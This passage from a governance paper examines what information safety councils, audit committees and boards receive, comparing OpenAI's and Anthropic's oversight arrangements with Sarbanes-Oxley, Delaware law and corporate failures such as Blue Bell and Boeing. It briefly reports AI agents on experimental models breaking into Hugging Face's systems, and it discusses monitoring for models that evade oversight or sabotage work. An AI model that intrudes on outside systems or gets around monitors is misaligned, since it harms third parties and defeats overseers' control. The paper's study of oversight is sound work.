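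The trial's original plan tested only whether the drugs helped. Before it looked at any results, the monitoring board asked for a threshold for harm as well. The investigators' preliminary report, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1989, gives the counts for encainide and flecainide up to the end of that March:

| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
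|---|---|---|
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat, and cardiac arrests | 33 | 9 |
| Deaths from all causes | 56 | 22 |

Patients taking the drugs had died about two and a half times as often as those on placebo. The board recommended stopping both drugs, and the trial stopped them in April 1989, after patients had been in it for an average of ten months.

No doctor in the trial could have worked this out alone. At these death rates, a doctor with 20 patients in the trial, half of them on one of the two drugs, would have expected about one death and could not have known which group that patient was in. The danger became visible only when someone added up the deaths across all the hospitals and knew which patients were taking the drugs.

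The trial continued with moricizine until 1991, when that drug was stopped too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who were not taking it.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overseer without formal authority gets its way only if it is informed and management is not. A data monitoring committee works in almost exactly this way. The trial's sponsor has no interim results of its own, so it has little basis for overruling the committee. If it did overrule the committee, it would also have to explain to regulators and ethics boards why it kept giving patients a drug that the committee thought was harming them.

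CAST is a strong example of information without a veto, but the conditions were favorable. The sponsor was a public institute with no drug to sell, and the board consisted of experts who could interpret the figures. A company whose future depends on a drug might resist more. Drug companies also have a reason to avoid seeing early results, because regulators may distrust a trial if the sponsor has looked at them. An AI developer can't easily avoid early results, because its engineers use them to improve the model during training. But it could have a separate team run some of the tests for dangerous abilities and send the results to the safety council first.

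### Audit committees and their three sources

After accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act gives a listed company's audit committee three sources of information, only one of which depends on the executives.

Under section 204, the outside auditor has to tell the audit committee about the company's most important accounting policies and any important written communications with management. It must also describe the alternative ways of treating a figure that it has discussed with management, the effect of each, and which one it prefers. The committee thus learns about options that management turned down, which an ordinary report would leave out. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, requires the auditor to share this information before its report goes into a public filing.

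A safety council could use a similar rule. Suppose a company's testers considered two ways of measuring whether a model helps with biological weapons, and the model looked much safer on one than the other. A report that included only the test they chose could be accurate and still mislead the council.

Staff are the audit committee's second source of information. Section 301 requires the committee to set up a procedure for complaints about accounting and auditing, including a way for employees to raise concerns confidentially and anonymously. This procedure is a legally required incident feed. But the committee designs it, and can let the company's lawyers sort the complaints first and pass on a summary.

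Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to sign a certificate with every quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about all significant weaknesses in the company's financial controls, and about any fraud, however small, that involves management or others with an important role in those controls. An executive who signs a false certificate risks action by the SEC, and the auditor or an employee might later contradict the executive.

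Section 301 also lets the audit committee hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and requires the company to pay for them. The committee decides how much money is appropriate. By comparison, fewer than half of the European data protection officers who have a budget manage it themselves, according to the EDPB.

The audit committee also has formal authority, since it appoints the outside auditor, sets its pay and can replace it. This helps explain why the auditor shares information with the committee. An auditor hired by the chief financial officer would have less reason to report a disagreement with that officer. The audit committee therefore supports the view that formal powers bring information, though the useful power here is over the source of the information. A safety council that could choose and dismiss the company's outside testers would have a similar power, even without a veto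 over releases.

All of these rights concern money. Sarbanes-Oxley requires Anthropic, as a listed company, to give its staff an anonymous way to report suspicious accounting to the audit committee. It doesn't require a similar channel for reporting a dangerous test result, although some newer AI laws protect employees who report safety concerns.

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law also lets any director of a Delaware company examine its books and records, not just its accounts, for a purpose reasonably related to the role. If the company objects, it has to show that the director's purpose is improper, and the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, can order it to comply. The court has described the right as "essentially unfettered". Because the right belongs to each director, a majority of the board can't simply vote to keep a dissenting colleague uninformed. The right has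 some limits, especially for legal advice. For example, a board can openly set up a committee that takes advice without that director, and a company can withhold advice about a dispute once it and the director are clearly on opposite sides.

A director's right to inspect books and records is one of the strongest information rights in law, but it has practical weaknesses. The director has to know what to ask for, and a lawsuit to enforce the right may end too late to affect the decision the director is worried about. It is also unclear whether the right would let a director run tests on an AI model. Members of a safety council who are not directors don't have this right.

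Delaware law gives directors little reason to look for information beyond what management provides. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems, but the law protects them when they rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them. A director who reads the chief executive's summary and asks no questions will usually be safe from liability, so demanding the underlying files may damage their working relationship for no benefit.

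### What auditors would need to see at an AI company

Internal auditors have the broadest claim to information, though it comes mainly from professional standards. Under these standards, as Gomez and colleagues describe them, auditors should have unrestricted access to the data, records, systems, property and people they need for their work. At an AI company, a literal reading could include the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training and needed to run a copy. Anyone who stole them could use the model without the company's safeguards.

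Gomez and colleagues therefore ask what an auditor needs to answer each kind of question. They take their four layers of information from earlier work by Homewood and colleagues on outside reviews of AI companies' safety policies.

| Layer | What an auditor can judge with it | Harm if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Structural, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Who is responsible, and whom they report to | Low, mostly embarrassment |
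| Procedural, such as system documents and testing methods | Whether a safeguard is well designed | Moderate, since attackers learn how safeguards work |
| Operational, such as interviews and incident records | Whether people do what the procedures require | Medium to high, since it exposes weak points |
| Technical, such as logs, test results and weights | Whether the model and its safeguards behave as the company reports | Highest |

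An auditor who wants to know whether the board receives reports on dangerous abilities mostly doesn't need technical material. Such an audit costs little, interferes little with engineers' work and stays useful for longer than a test of a particular model. But it can give false reassurance, because charts and manuals can look fine even when a company's practices are poor. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, yet it failed to fix known weaknesses in its software. Gomez and colleagues also cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

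Gomez and colleagues suggest several ways to give auditors technical access without making theft much easier. Auditors could work in a clean room, a closed environment that nothing leaves without permission. The company could also limit how long they have access or how many queries they can make, and record what they do. The company's own auditors already work behind its security systems, whereas hiring an outside firm would mean sharing more with outsiders. A mixed team could let only the head of audit see the most sensitive material, while outside specialists work from that person's answers.

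When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk (the risk that a model might secretly undermine the company's work), Anthropic gave it written answers, interviews and responses to a checklist of assumptions. METR rated the strength of the evidence for each assumption. It could find gaps in Anthropic's reasoning this way, but it mostly had to trust Anthropic about the underlying facts. If Anthropic had been mistaken about what its logs contained, METR probably would not have found out.

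Items in the technical layer carry very different risks. Gomez and colleagues warn that leaked test results could themselves help someone cause serious harm, but a leaked summary of results is still much less dangerous than a stolen model. A safety council could have the right to see every test result and to run its own tests through a monitored connection, without receiving a copy of the weights. Security would then be a poor reason to withhold the company's test results, though still a good reason to refuse the council a copy of the model.

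Management would usually control that connection. A limit of a thousand queries a day might be a sensible precaution, or just low enough to stop the council from finding anything. Under the Inspector General Act, an attorney general who blocks an investigation for security reasons has to put that in writing, and Congress learns of it. An AI company could adopt a similar rule for its safety council, requiring any executive who restricts access on security grounds to give the full board written reasons.

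## What AI companies guarantee their own safety bodies

No law gives an AI company's safety council the kind of access to information that a data protection officer or an audit committee has. The council's rights come mainly from the company's own documents, sometimes written after bargaining with a regulator. OpenAI's arrangements are among the easiest to examine because two state attorneys general reviewed its restructuring in 2025 and put some of its promises in writing.

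### OpenAI's agreement with California

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn the company that its nonprofit (now the OpenAI Foundation) controls into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. California's attorney general could have objected, because the state supervises charities that hold assets there. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists what OpenAI promised if he did not object. Delaware obtained nearly the same promises, which appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

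Under the memorandum, the SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit's board, outside the company it oversees. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release without showing that anyone broke a rule, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

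That contract may settle whether management needs approval to start using a new model inside the company. The memorandum says the committee oversees development as well as deployment, but the strongest measure it mentions is halting a release. OpenAI must send the contract and any material changes to the attorney general but doesn't have to publish them.

The memorandum gives its main information right to the SSC's chair, who at the time was the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The chair can't be a director of the company but can observe every meeting of its board and committees. The chair also receives everything the company's board regularly receives, plus anything else it receives about AI safety and security.

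The chair receives this information without having to ask for it, but the right covers only what the company's directors have been told. If a test shows that a model can get around its safeguards, and the executives decide not to tell the board, this part of the memorandum gives the chair no right to the result.

Those directors could even hear less as a result. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive shares less with a board that is more likely to take over the decision. At OpenAI, an executive might speak less freely because someone whose committee can halt a release may be listening to every board meeting. A list of information the company's board must always receive would help, but the memorandum doesn't include one.

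The other members of the SSC have no such right under the memorandum and may have to rely on the chair. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, lets the whole committee "require reports and information from OpenAI Leadership" as needed for the board's oversight. This power covers information the company's board never received, but the committee has to know what to ask for.

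When OpenAI announced the committee's current role in September 2024, it said that executives would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. It said the committee would also get regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, and on monitoring after release. The memorandum doesn't repeat these promises. It refers to a board resolution from that month and quotes only the committee's general duty to oversee and review. If OpenAI keeps its promises, the committee has much better information than the memorandum guarantees.

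The memorandum looks strongest on model access. The company has to give the nonprofit free access to its research, models, tools and staff, as far as the nonprofit reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The company can't end the arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent. By comparison, a Delaware director whose company refuses access to its records has to go to court.

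But this right belongs to the nonprofit, so the SSC would need the support of the nonprofit's board, many of whose members are also directors of the company. The states may also have intended the right for the nonprofit's charitable work. Delaware's attorney general described access to technology, alongside the financial terms, as part of treating the nonprofit fairly in the deal. Still, a request to test a model for dangerous abilities would seem to fit the wording, because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that very advanced AI benefits all of humanity.

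The SSC can't enforce the memorandum, because only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to it. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither party can end the agreement alone. The nonprofit has to notify the attorney general before making any material change to the SSC's authority. The attorney general's office can meet senior people from the company every quarter and members of the nonprofit's strategy committee twice a year. The memorandum doesn't provide for regular meetings with the SSC.

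Both states also tried to protect the committee's independence. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. Within a year of the restructuring, the nonprofit had to have at least one director, besides the chair, who did not sit on the company's board. The agreement therefore relies on more than information. If anything, it protects formal authority more firmly, since the power to halt a release exists whatever the company's board has decided, while the chair's information depends on what that board has heard.

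### The Safety Advisory Group sees more and decides less

The Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from across OpenAI. Before OpenAI deploys a model covered by its Preparedness Framework, staff run automated tests on the model and send the group a report on the results. The report includes anything that should affect how the group interprets the results, such as a problem with a test.

If the model looks dangerous enough to need special safeguards, the group gets a second report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders, and can get independent experts to comment on the evidence. The framework therefore gives the group automatic, early and fairly detailed access to evaluations before deployment.

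The group's formal position is much weaker. The chief executive or a designated alternative has the final say on deployment, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and chooses its chair. Management can also decide without the group's participation, and the framework states that the group can't "filibuster".

That last rule weakens the group's information right as well as its authority. If management had to wait for the group's recommendation, it would have to send the reports first. Since it can act without a recommendation, it can also act before the group has seen all the reports. The group may normally see every report, but that would be because management finds its advice useful or wants to follow its own policy.

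The SSC can halt a release, but it may have to ask for the detailed results that the Safety Advisory Group receives. The group can only advise management, and the framework doesn't require management to tell the SSC when it rejects that advice. Requiring this would take little effort. The SSC would receive only the cases where well-informed people disagreed, and it wouldn't have to guess which reports to request.

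Under the framework, any employee can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. An engineer who thinks the summary misrepresents a test can then raise a concern. OpenAI promises to track and investigate reports of possible violations, but the framework doesn't require it to pass them to the SSC. Staff can also write to the committee themselves. Three dismissed safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, did so in 2026 with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which they addressed to the SSC and OpenAI's other oversight bodies.

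### Models that stay inside the company

OpenAI's two main safety policies differ in how they treat models that the company uses only internally.

The Preparedness Framework covers "significant agents deployed only internally" (agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) if they go substantially beyond what earlier models could do. It can also apply to an unfinished model if the company forecasts that the model might pose a severe risk during development. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies in unclear cases, so it has some control over which models it hears about.

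The framework has two danger levels. A High model could make existing risks of severe harm significantly worse, and a Critical model could create a new kind of threat. Some of the framework's rules apply well before release. A model with High cybersecurity abilities needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before the company uses it internally on a large scale, and a Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development.

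In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to show how it complies with California's AI law and the EU code. The policy covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model might get around human oversight. If a model used only by OpenAI's staff could help someone design a biological weapon but showed no sign of evading control, the Preparedness Framework might cover it, but the newer policy apparently would not. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new policy, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, so the narrower scope doesn't replace the broader one.

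The newer policy gives the SSC a right to see material changes to the policy itself, but no right to regular incident reports. When OpenAI identifies a possible safety incident, its procedures call for someone to judge how serious it is and notify "appropriate internal teams". The policy covers investigations and reports to regulators in some detail, but doesn't mention telling the SSC or any board about an incident.

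In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Even with a right to know everything management knew, the SSC would not have learned of the attack any sooner, because incident reports depend on the company's monitoring.

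In August, OpenAI acknowledged a gap in that monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest and had not covered every case in which a model in training or use could operate tools. OpenAI has since built a system that looks for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. The most urgent alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work.

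This incident feed is much faster than what most overseers have, but it goes to staff rather than to the SSC. It makes sense to send alerts to people who can stop the activity, and a part-time committee couldn't respond at all hours. The SSC could still have a right to hear about every serious incident within a few days and to see how many alerts the teams dismissed, but the August post doesn't provide for either.

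The need for such a right grew in September, when OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at its Critical level for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. If the requirement becomes a firm rule, there will be a document for each such run that an overseer could have a right to see long before release.

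By November, OpenAI required models and their safeguards to pass a safety review before employees could use them outside the research environment, and another before release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). If the SSC's approval right covers the decision to use a model internally, management can no longer start that use without the committee knowing; otherwise, management is reviewing its own decision. Disagreements about whether to disclose an incident publicly go to the Safety Advisory Group, so that group at least learns of the disputed incidents.

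OpenAI also began letting outsiders examine its models and safeguards more closely. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot starting with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Even generous access for outside assessors would not amount to model access for the SSC unless the committee could choose the assessors or set their questions.

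### Anthropic's trust chooses the directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's directors and removes them if necessary, but unlike OpenAI's committee, it does not review models itself. To make these decisions well, trustees need to know how the directors behave, including what they learned about a danger and what they did next. Trustees don't necessarily need to read each test report.

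The agreement that created the trust would be the best guide to the trustees' rights. In October 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that this agreement wasn't public and that the trust didn't have to make public filings. At that point the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats, and one of the four was vacant.

Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust's shares gave it a right to notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. Notice gives the trustees time to object publicly or replace directors, but not the power to block the action. Such a right would fit a merger better than a model release, which is ordinary business for an AI company.

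As a shareholder, the trust presumably also has the right under Delaware law to inspect some corporate records, such as board minutes, for a proper purpose. This right is narrower than a director's right to inspect, and it has the same weakness as the right of OpenAI's SSC chair, because board minutes won't include a test result that nobody told the board about. However, a director elected by the trust could ask for the underlying records, and the trust could choose directors willing to do that.

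Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has offered both bodies more than this. The May 2025 version required the executives who approved a model to tell the board and the trust of their decision before going ahead, and to share the report on the model's capabilities and any internal or external feedback on it. The Responsible Scaling Officer would also update the board on substantial breaches of the policy. This gave the board a limited incident feed and the trust something close to pre-deployment evaluation access, though only after management had made its decision.

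Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and introduced public risk reports, which it planned to issue every three to six months. Trustees can read these without depending on management to pass them on. But a public report can leave out sensitive details that an overseer may need, and a report every few months can come too late for a decision about a particular model.

Anthropic's prospectus covers votes in detail. Its opening description of the trust sets out which directors the trustees choose and what their shares can't do, but not what information the trustees are entitled to. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thought the trust looked more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. If that is right, even excellent information about models might not change much, because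 the trustees may not see acting on it as their job.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to repeat every year, ends with a commentary from the trust, giving the trustees a way to address the public. This could give a body without a veto some influence, since trustees could say that they had asked for information and not received it. But they may be reluctant to air a dispute in the company's own report.

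### What Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI publish

Other companies disclose less. In its 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind named internal councils that could review and approve its response when a model approached a dangerous level of ability. One of them, the AGI Safety Council, focuses on risks from very advanced AI. A council that approves a response plan presumably sees the test results behind it, but the company didn't say in the framework how much of the evidence a council gets or whether it can insist on more.

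Microsoft's 2025 framework left decisions on dangerous models to executives or people they choose. It also said that the company's usual internal audit and board oversight applied, but didn't specify how the auditors' usual access works for AI models or which results the board receives.

Meta's framework from the same year gave release decisions to senior executives and set out no separate right for its directors. Meta has an Oversight Board, but it deals with content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Under xAI's 2025 framework, named staff called risk owners managed particular dangers. Naming them makes it easier to know whom to blame, but they work for management and are not a check on it.

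The overseers at these companies may know more than the published policies entitle them to, but weak guarantees seem to be common. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

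Some of the criteria cover whether a board committee and a body outside the board oversee decisions about risk. Another covers whether the company has a system for gathering information about risk and reporting it to senior management and the board. A company can get credit for having a committee even if it promises that committee very little information. The oversight scores are therefore a poor measure of information rights, although the low totals give no reason to think that those rights are better than the other practices scored.

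### What the law sends to AI companies' directors

Legislators have started to fill a small part of this gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can use it to report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act.

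The company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, without being asked. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. This is the closest AI law comes to the complaints procedure that Sarbanes-Oxley requires for audit committees.

However, a concern raised just after one quarterly report might wait three months for the next, and the company could release the model in question before then. The rule also covers only what employees choose to report, so a bad test result that nobody complains about doesn't reach the directors this way.

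These reports may not reach OpenAI's SSC. SB 53 refers to the developer's own officers and directors, and OpenAI makes a subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with the Act. If the main company's board receives the reports, the SSC's chair has a right to them because they concern safety. If the reports stay within the subsidiary, the chair would have to ask for them.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The Act doesn't require them to send the summary to their own directors. A state agency can therefore have a firmer right to this document than the company's own overseers. A company could fix this by copying its safety council on everything it sends to a regulator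 about safety.

The EU code sets more detailed requirements for how a company organises oversight, but only for companies that sign it. Under Commitment 8, signatories must decide who oversees the most serious risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that the whole process is adequate. The assurance goes to the board in its supervisory role or to another suitable independent body. This arrangement resembles Schuett's proposal for internal audit.

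Commitment 8 also requires that the people with these responsibilities have access to information, but it doesn't list the documents they must receive or set a deadline. A company can also choose which body oversees its work. For EU purposes, OpenAI gives this role to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which provides its models in Europe. Both the SSC and the Irish board see material changes to the policy, but the code doesn't entitle the SSC to the underlying information. The code also focuses on models that companies put on the European market, which limits what it can do about a model that a company never releases.

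New York's RAISE Act adds little for directors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments brought it closer to California's law before its planned start on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but has no equivalent of California's quarterly reports to directors. The deadline may help directors indirectly, because the company has to find out quickly what happened. An overseer with a right to request reports could then ask for a copy of the incident report.

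### The three kinds of overseer compared

In the table below, a right to information is "guaranteed" if a law or binding agreement provides it, and "discretionary" if it rests on the company's own policy or practice, which the company can change or bypass. A right is "absent" if the published rules cover the subject but don't include it, and "unpublished" if outsiders can't tell whether it exists.

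Older kinds of overseer don't deal with AI models, so their entries show the nearest equivalent. A data protection officer's equivalent of a test result is the impact assessment, and an audit committee's is the auditor's findings. The equivalent of model access is seeing the data, records or books themselves. The entries show what the rules provide, but organisations don't always follow those rules.

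| | Pre-deployment evaluation access | Incident feed | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Statutory compliance body** | Guaranteed for data protection officers, absent for inspectors general | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| **Audit committee** | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Guaranteed, through the auditor |
| **Safety council:** OpenAI's SSC | Guaranteed to the chair if the company's board receives it, otherwise discretionary | Guaranteed to the chair if the company's board receives it, otherwise discretionary | Guaranteed to the nonprofit, discretionary for the committee |
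| **Safety council:** OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Discretionary | Absent, except for disputes over disclosure | Discretionary |
| **Safety council:** Anthropic's trust | Discretionary | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| **Safety council:** Google DeepMind's councils | Discretionary | Unpublished | Unpublished |

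## Company failures in which the board lacked the facts

Written rules show what an overseer is entitled to know, but not whether knowing it would change anything. Company disasters give some evidence of whether it would, because courts and investigators often work out afterwards who knew what. Boards of directors are a useful test because they already have formal powers that many safety councils lack, such as dismissing the chief executive, closing a factory or withdrawing a product. If a board fails to act on a danger because nobody told it, a veto would not have helped.

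The boards of three American companies seem to have lacked the facts: the ice cream maker Blue Bell, the aircraft maker Boeing and the bank Wells Fargo. At the Swiss bank Credit Suisse, the people responsible for controlling risk had the figures but still did too little.

### The duty to find out

All three American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law once required little of directors who didn't know what their staff were doing. In 1963 the state's Supreme Court ruled that directors had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage" unless they had reason for suspicion.

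The rule changed after a scandal at Caremark, a healthcare company that paid out about $250 million over claims that it had rewarded doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf for failing to supervise its staff. Allen (1996), the head of Delaware's business court, reasoned in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* that a board can't supervise a company without relevant and timely information. Directors must therefore try in good faith to make sure that the company has a reporting system good enough to bring them important facts routinely. They can decide how detailed the system should be.

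The Caremark duty requires directors to arrange in advance for information to reach them, so that they don't have to guess what to demand. Unlike an information right, it doesn't entitle them to any particular document, though they could already demand almost anything. In 2023 the same court held, in a case about McDonald's, that executives owe a similar duty within their own areas, which can include reporting serious warning signs upwards.

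Shareholders rarely prove a breach. Allen called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on, and thought the difficulty was probably good for shareholders, since capable people might otherwise refuse to become directors. Under Stone v. Ritter, a 2006 ruling, a shareholder has to show either that the directors set up no reporting system at all, or that they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. The directors must have known they were neglecting their duty, so carelessness isn't enough.

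Caremark's directors would probably have won the shareholder lawsuit against them. They had an ethics committee, an outside auditor who found no serious weakness in the company's controls, and lawyers who thought its contracts with doctors were legal. But the company pleaded guilty to mail fraud. A decent reporting system can still give a board reassuring reports that turn out to be wrong.

### Blue Bell's listeria tests

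In early 2015, inspectors found listeria in Blue Bell ice cream, and federal health officials linked the contamination to ten infections, three of them fatal. The company recalled all its products, closed its three plants and laid off more than a third of its staff.

Jack Marchand, a shareholder, used his right to inspect company records to obtain the board's minutes from January 2014 onwards. *Jack L. Marchand II v. John W. Barnhill, Jr* (Slights, 2018) sets out what the minutes recorded and what tests found over the same months.

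| Date | What tests and inspectors found | What the board's minutes record |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Listeria at the Oklahoma plant | Nothing about listeria |
| April 2014 | Listeria there again, and three counts of coliform bacteria above the legal limit of 20, the highest being 105 | A report on operations at two plants, with no details |
| September and October 2014 | No new results cited | Outside audits had gone well |
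| January to mid-February 2015 | The dangerous species of listeria, first in the company's own tests at its Texas plant and then in products tested by two states | Nothing at a meeting on 19 February |
| Late February 2015 | A first recall, on about 23 February | The chief executive mentions the recall on 25 February and says more information will follow |

The early results were a less obvious warning than they seem now. They showed bacteria from the listeria group, most of which are harmless to people, and according to a later inspection report, the bacteria were in areas that didn't touch food. But positive results kept coming, and VanHofwegen, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, counts ten listeria reports that reached management in the year before the outbreak.

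According to the complaint, Paul Kruse, the chief executive, and his cousin Greg Bridges, who ran the plants, did not pass the facts on to their fellow directors. Hunton Andrews Kurth (2019) quotes the allegations that persuaded the Supreme Court, including that the board had no food safety committee and that no regular process required management to keep it informed. The board met every month and heard about new equipment, new staff and good audit results. These reports were much like those of Milgrom's salesman, who shows buyers the most favourable facts and leaves out the rest.

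Slights dismissed the case in 2018. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, an outside laboratory, an outside auditor and frequent government inspections, and Bridges regularly reported to the board on operations. Slights thought Marchand was complaining that the system had worked badly, when the law required him to show that there was none. The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). According to Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, the complaint supported an inference that the directors had made no good-faith effort to set up a system at board level. The manuals and laboratory tests kept management informed, but the board never saw the results. An AI company could likewise test its models thoroughly without its board seeing the results.

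The Supreme Court decided only that the suit could go ahead. At that stage a court accepts the shareholder's specific allegations as true and draws reasonable inferences in the shareholder's favour. The parties settled in 2020 for $60 million, so no trial established what the directors knew. Minutes are brief, so someone may have mentioned listeria at a meeting without anyone recording it.

If the allegations are right, directors who had seen the April 2014 results could have used their own authority to order a deep clean, have the ice cream itself tested, or close the Oklahoma plant ten months before the first recall.

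It is less clear that the board would have acted on the test results. Three directors besides Kruse were members of his family. After the outbreak, the board voted to divide his jobs as chief executive, president and chairman among different people. Kruse objected and threatened to resign, and in February 2016 the board reversed its vote, with only two directors opposed. By then everyone on the board knew that three people had died. This suggests that the board's lack of independence would have limited its response to the test results, although it is easier to ask a chief executive to close one plant for cleaning than to give up two jobs.

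Kruse's conduct also shows the risk of relying on an executive to volunteer bad news. Prosecutors alleged that he rejected a draft press release about two contaminated products on 17 February 2015, according to barfblog's *Blue Bell's Ex.-CEO charged in conspiracy to cover up Listeria outbreak*. The board met two days later. The Department of Justice charged him with seven felonies over alleged efforts to conceal the contamination from customers. A jury could not reach a verdict in 2022, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 2023.

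### Boeing before and after the first crash

Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. In October 2018, that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the plane crashed, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way in March 2019, killing 157.

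People inside Boeing had known for years that the software could be dangerous. In a simulator session in 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when it switched on by mistake, long enough to lose a real aircraft. Boeing still left the software out of the pilots' manual.

In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let most of a shareholder suit against Boeing's directors go ahead. The shareholders alleged that the board had set up no way of overseeing safety before the Lion Air crash, and that it ignored warnings between that crash and the second one (The D&O Diary, 2021).

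Boeing's first failure is much like Blue Bell's. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board didn't regularly discuss it, and management's reports dealt mainly with production and sales. Engineers had no established way of raising a safety concern with the directors. Boeing's audit committee had the usual legal rights to information, but those rights concern accounts, and nobody had a comparable duty to tell the directors about a simulator test.

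Lack of information explains the second failure less well. Every director knew that a nearly new aircraft had crashed, and within weeks newspapers reported that Boeing hadn't told pilots about the software. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured the board that the MAX was safe, and the shareholders alleged that the directors accepted this without looking into it themselves. The directors had more than four months to question the engineers, and could have pressed Boeing to ground the MAX until it was fixed.

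A right to ask questions does little for a board that doesn't ask any. A rule that automatically sent the engineers' hazard assessments to Boeing's directors might have done more, since they could then have stayed uninformed only by ignoring documents they had received. Even then, directors without a background in aviation might have accepted CEO Dennis Muilenburg's explanation of the assessments.

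Boeing's case never reached trial either, because the parties settled for $237.5 million. Boeing also agreed to create an ombudsperson to whom staff could take concerns, add a director with safety experience, and keep the jobs of chairman and chief executive separate. The ombudsperson is a source of information, but the other two changes add expertise and independence, so the negotiators evidently didn't expect better information to be enough.

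### Wells Fargo's missing 5,000 dismissals

For years, employees at Wells Fargo's branches opened accounts that customers had not asked for, because they couldn't otherwise meet the sales targets their managers set. In September 2016 regulators fined the bank $185 million, and the announcement revealed that it had dismissed about 5,300 people for this over five years. Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives* reports that the board says it did not know this total until then.

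Sixteen months earlier, in May 2015, management had told the board's risk committee of about 230 dismissals. The two figures cover different periods, but that can't explain most of the gap. A director who hears that a very large bank has dismissed 230 people may well conclude that it got rid of some dishonest employees, whereas a figure in the thousands points to the sales targets. The misleading number may have been worse for the board than no number, because it gave directors a reason to stop asking.

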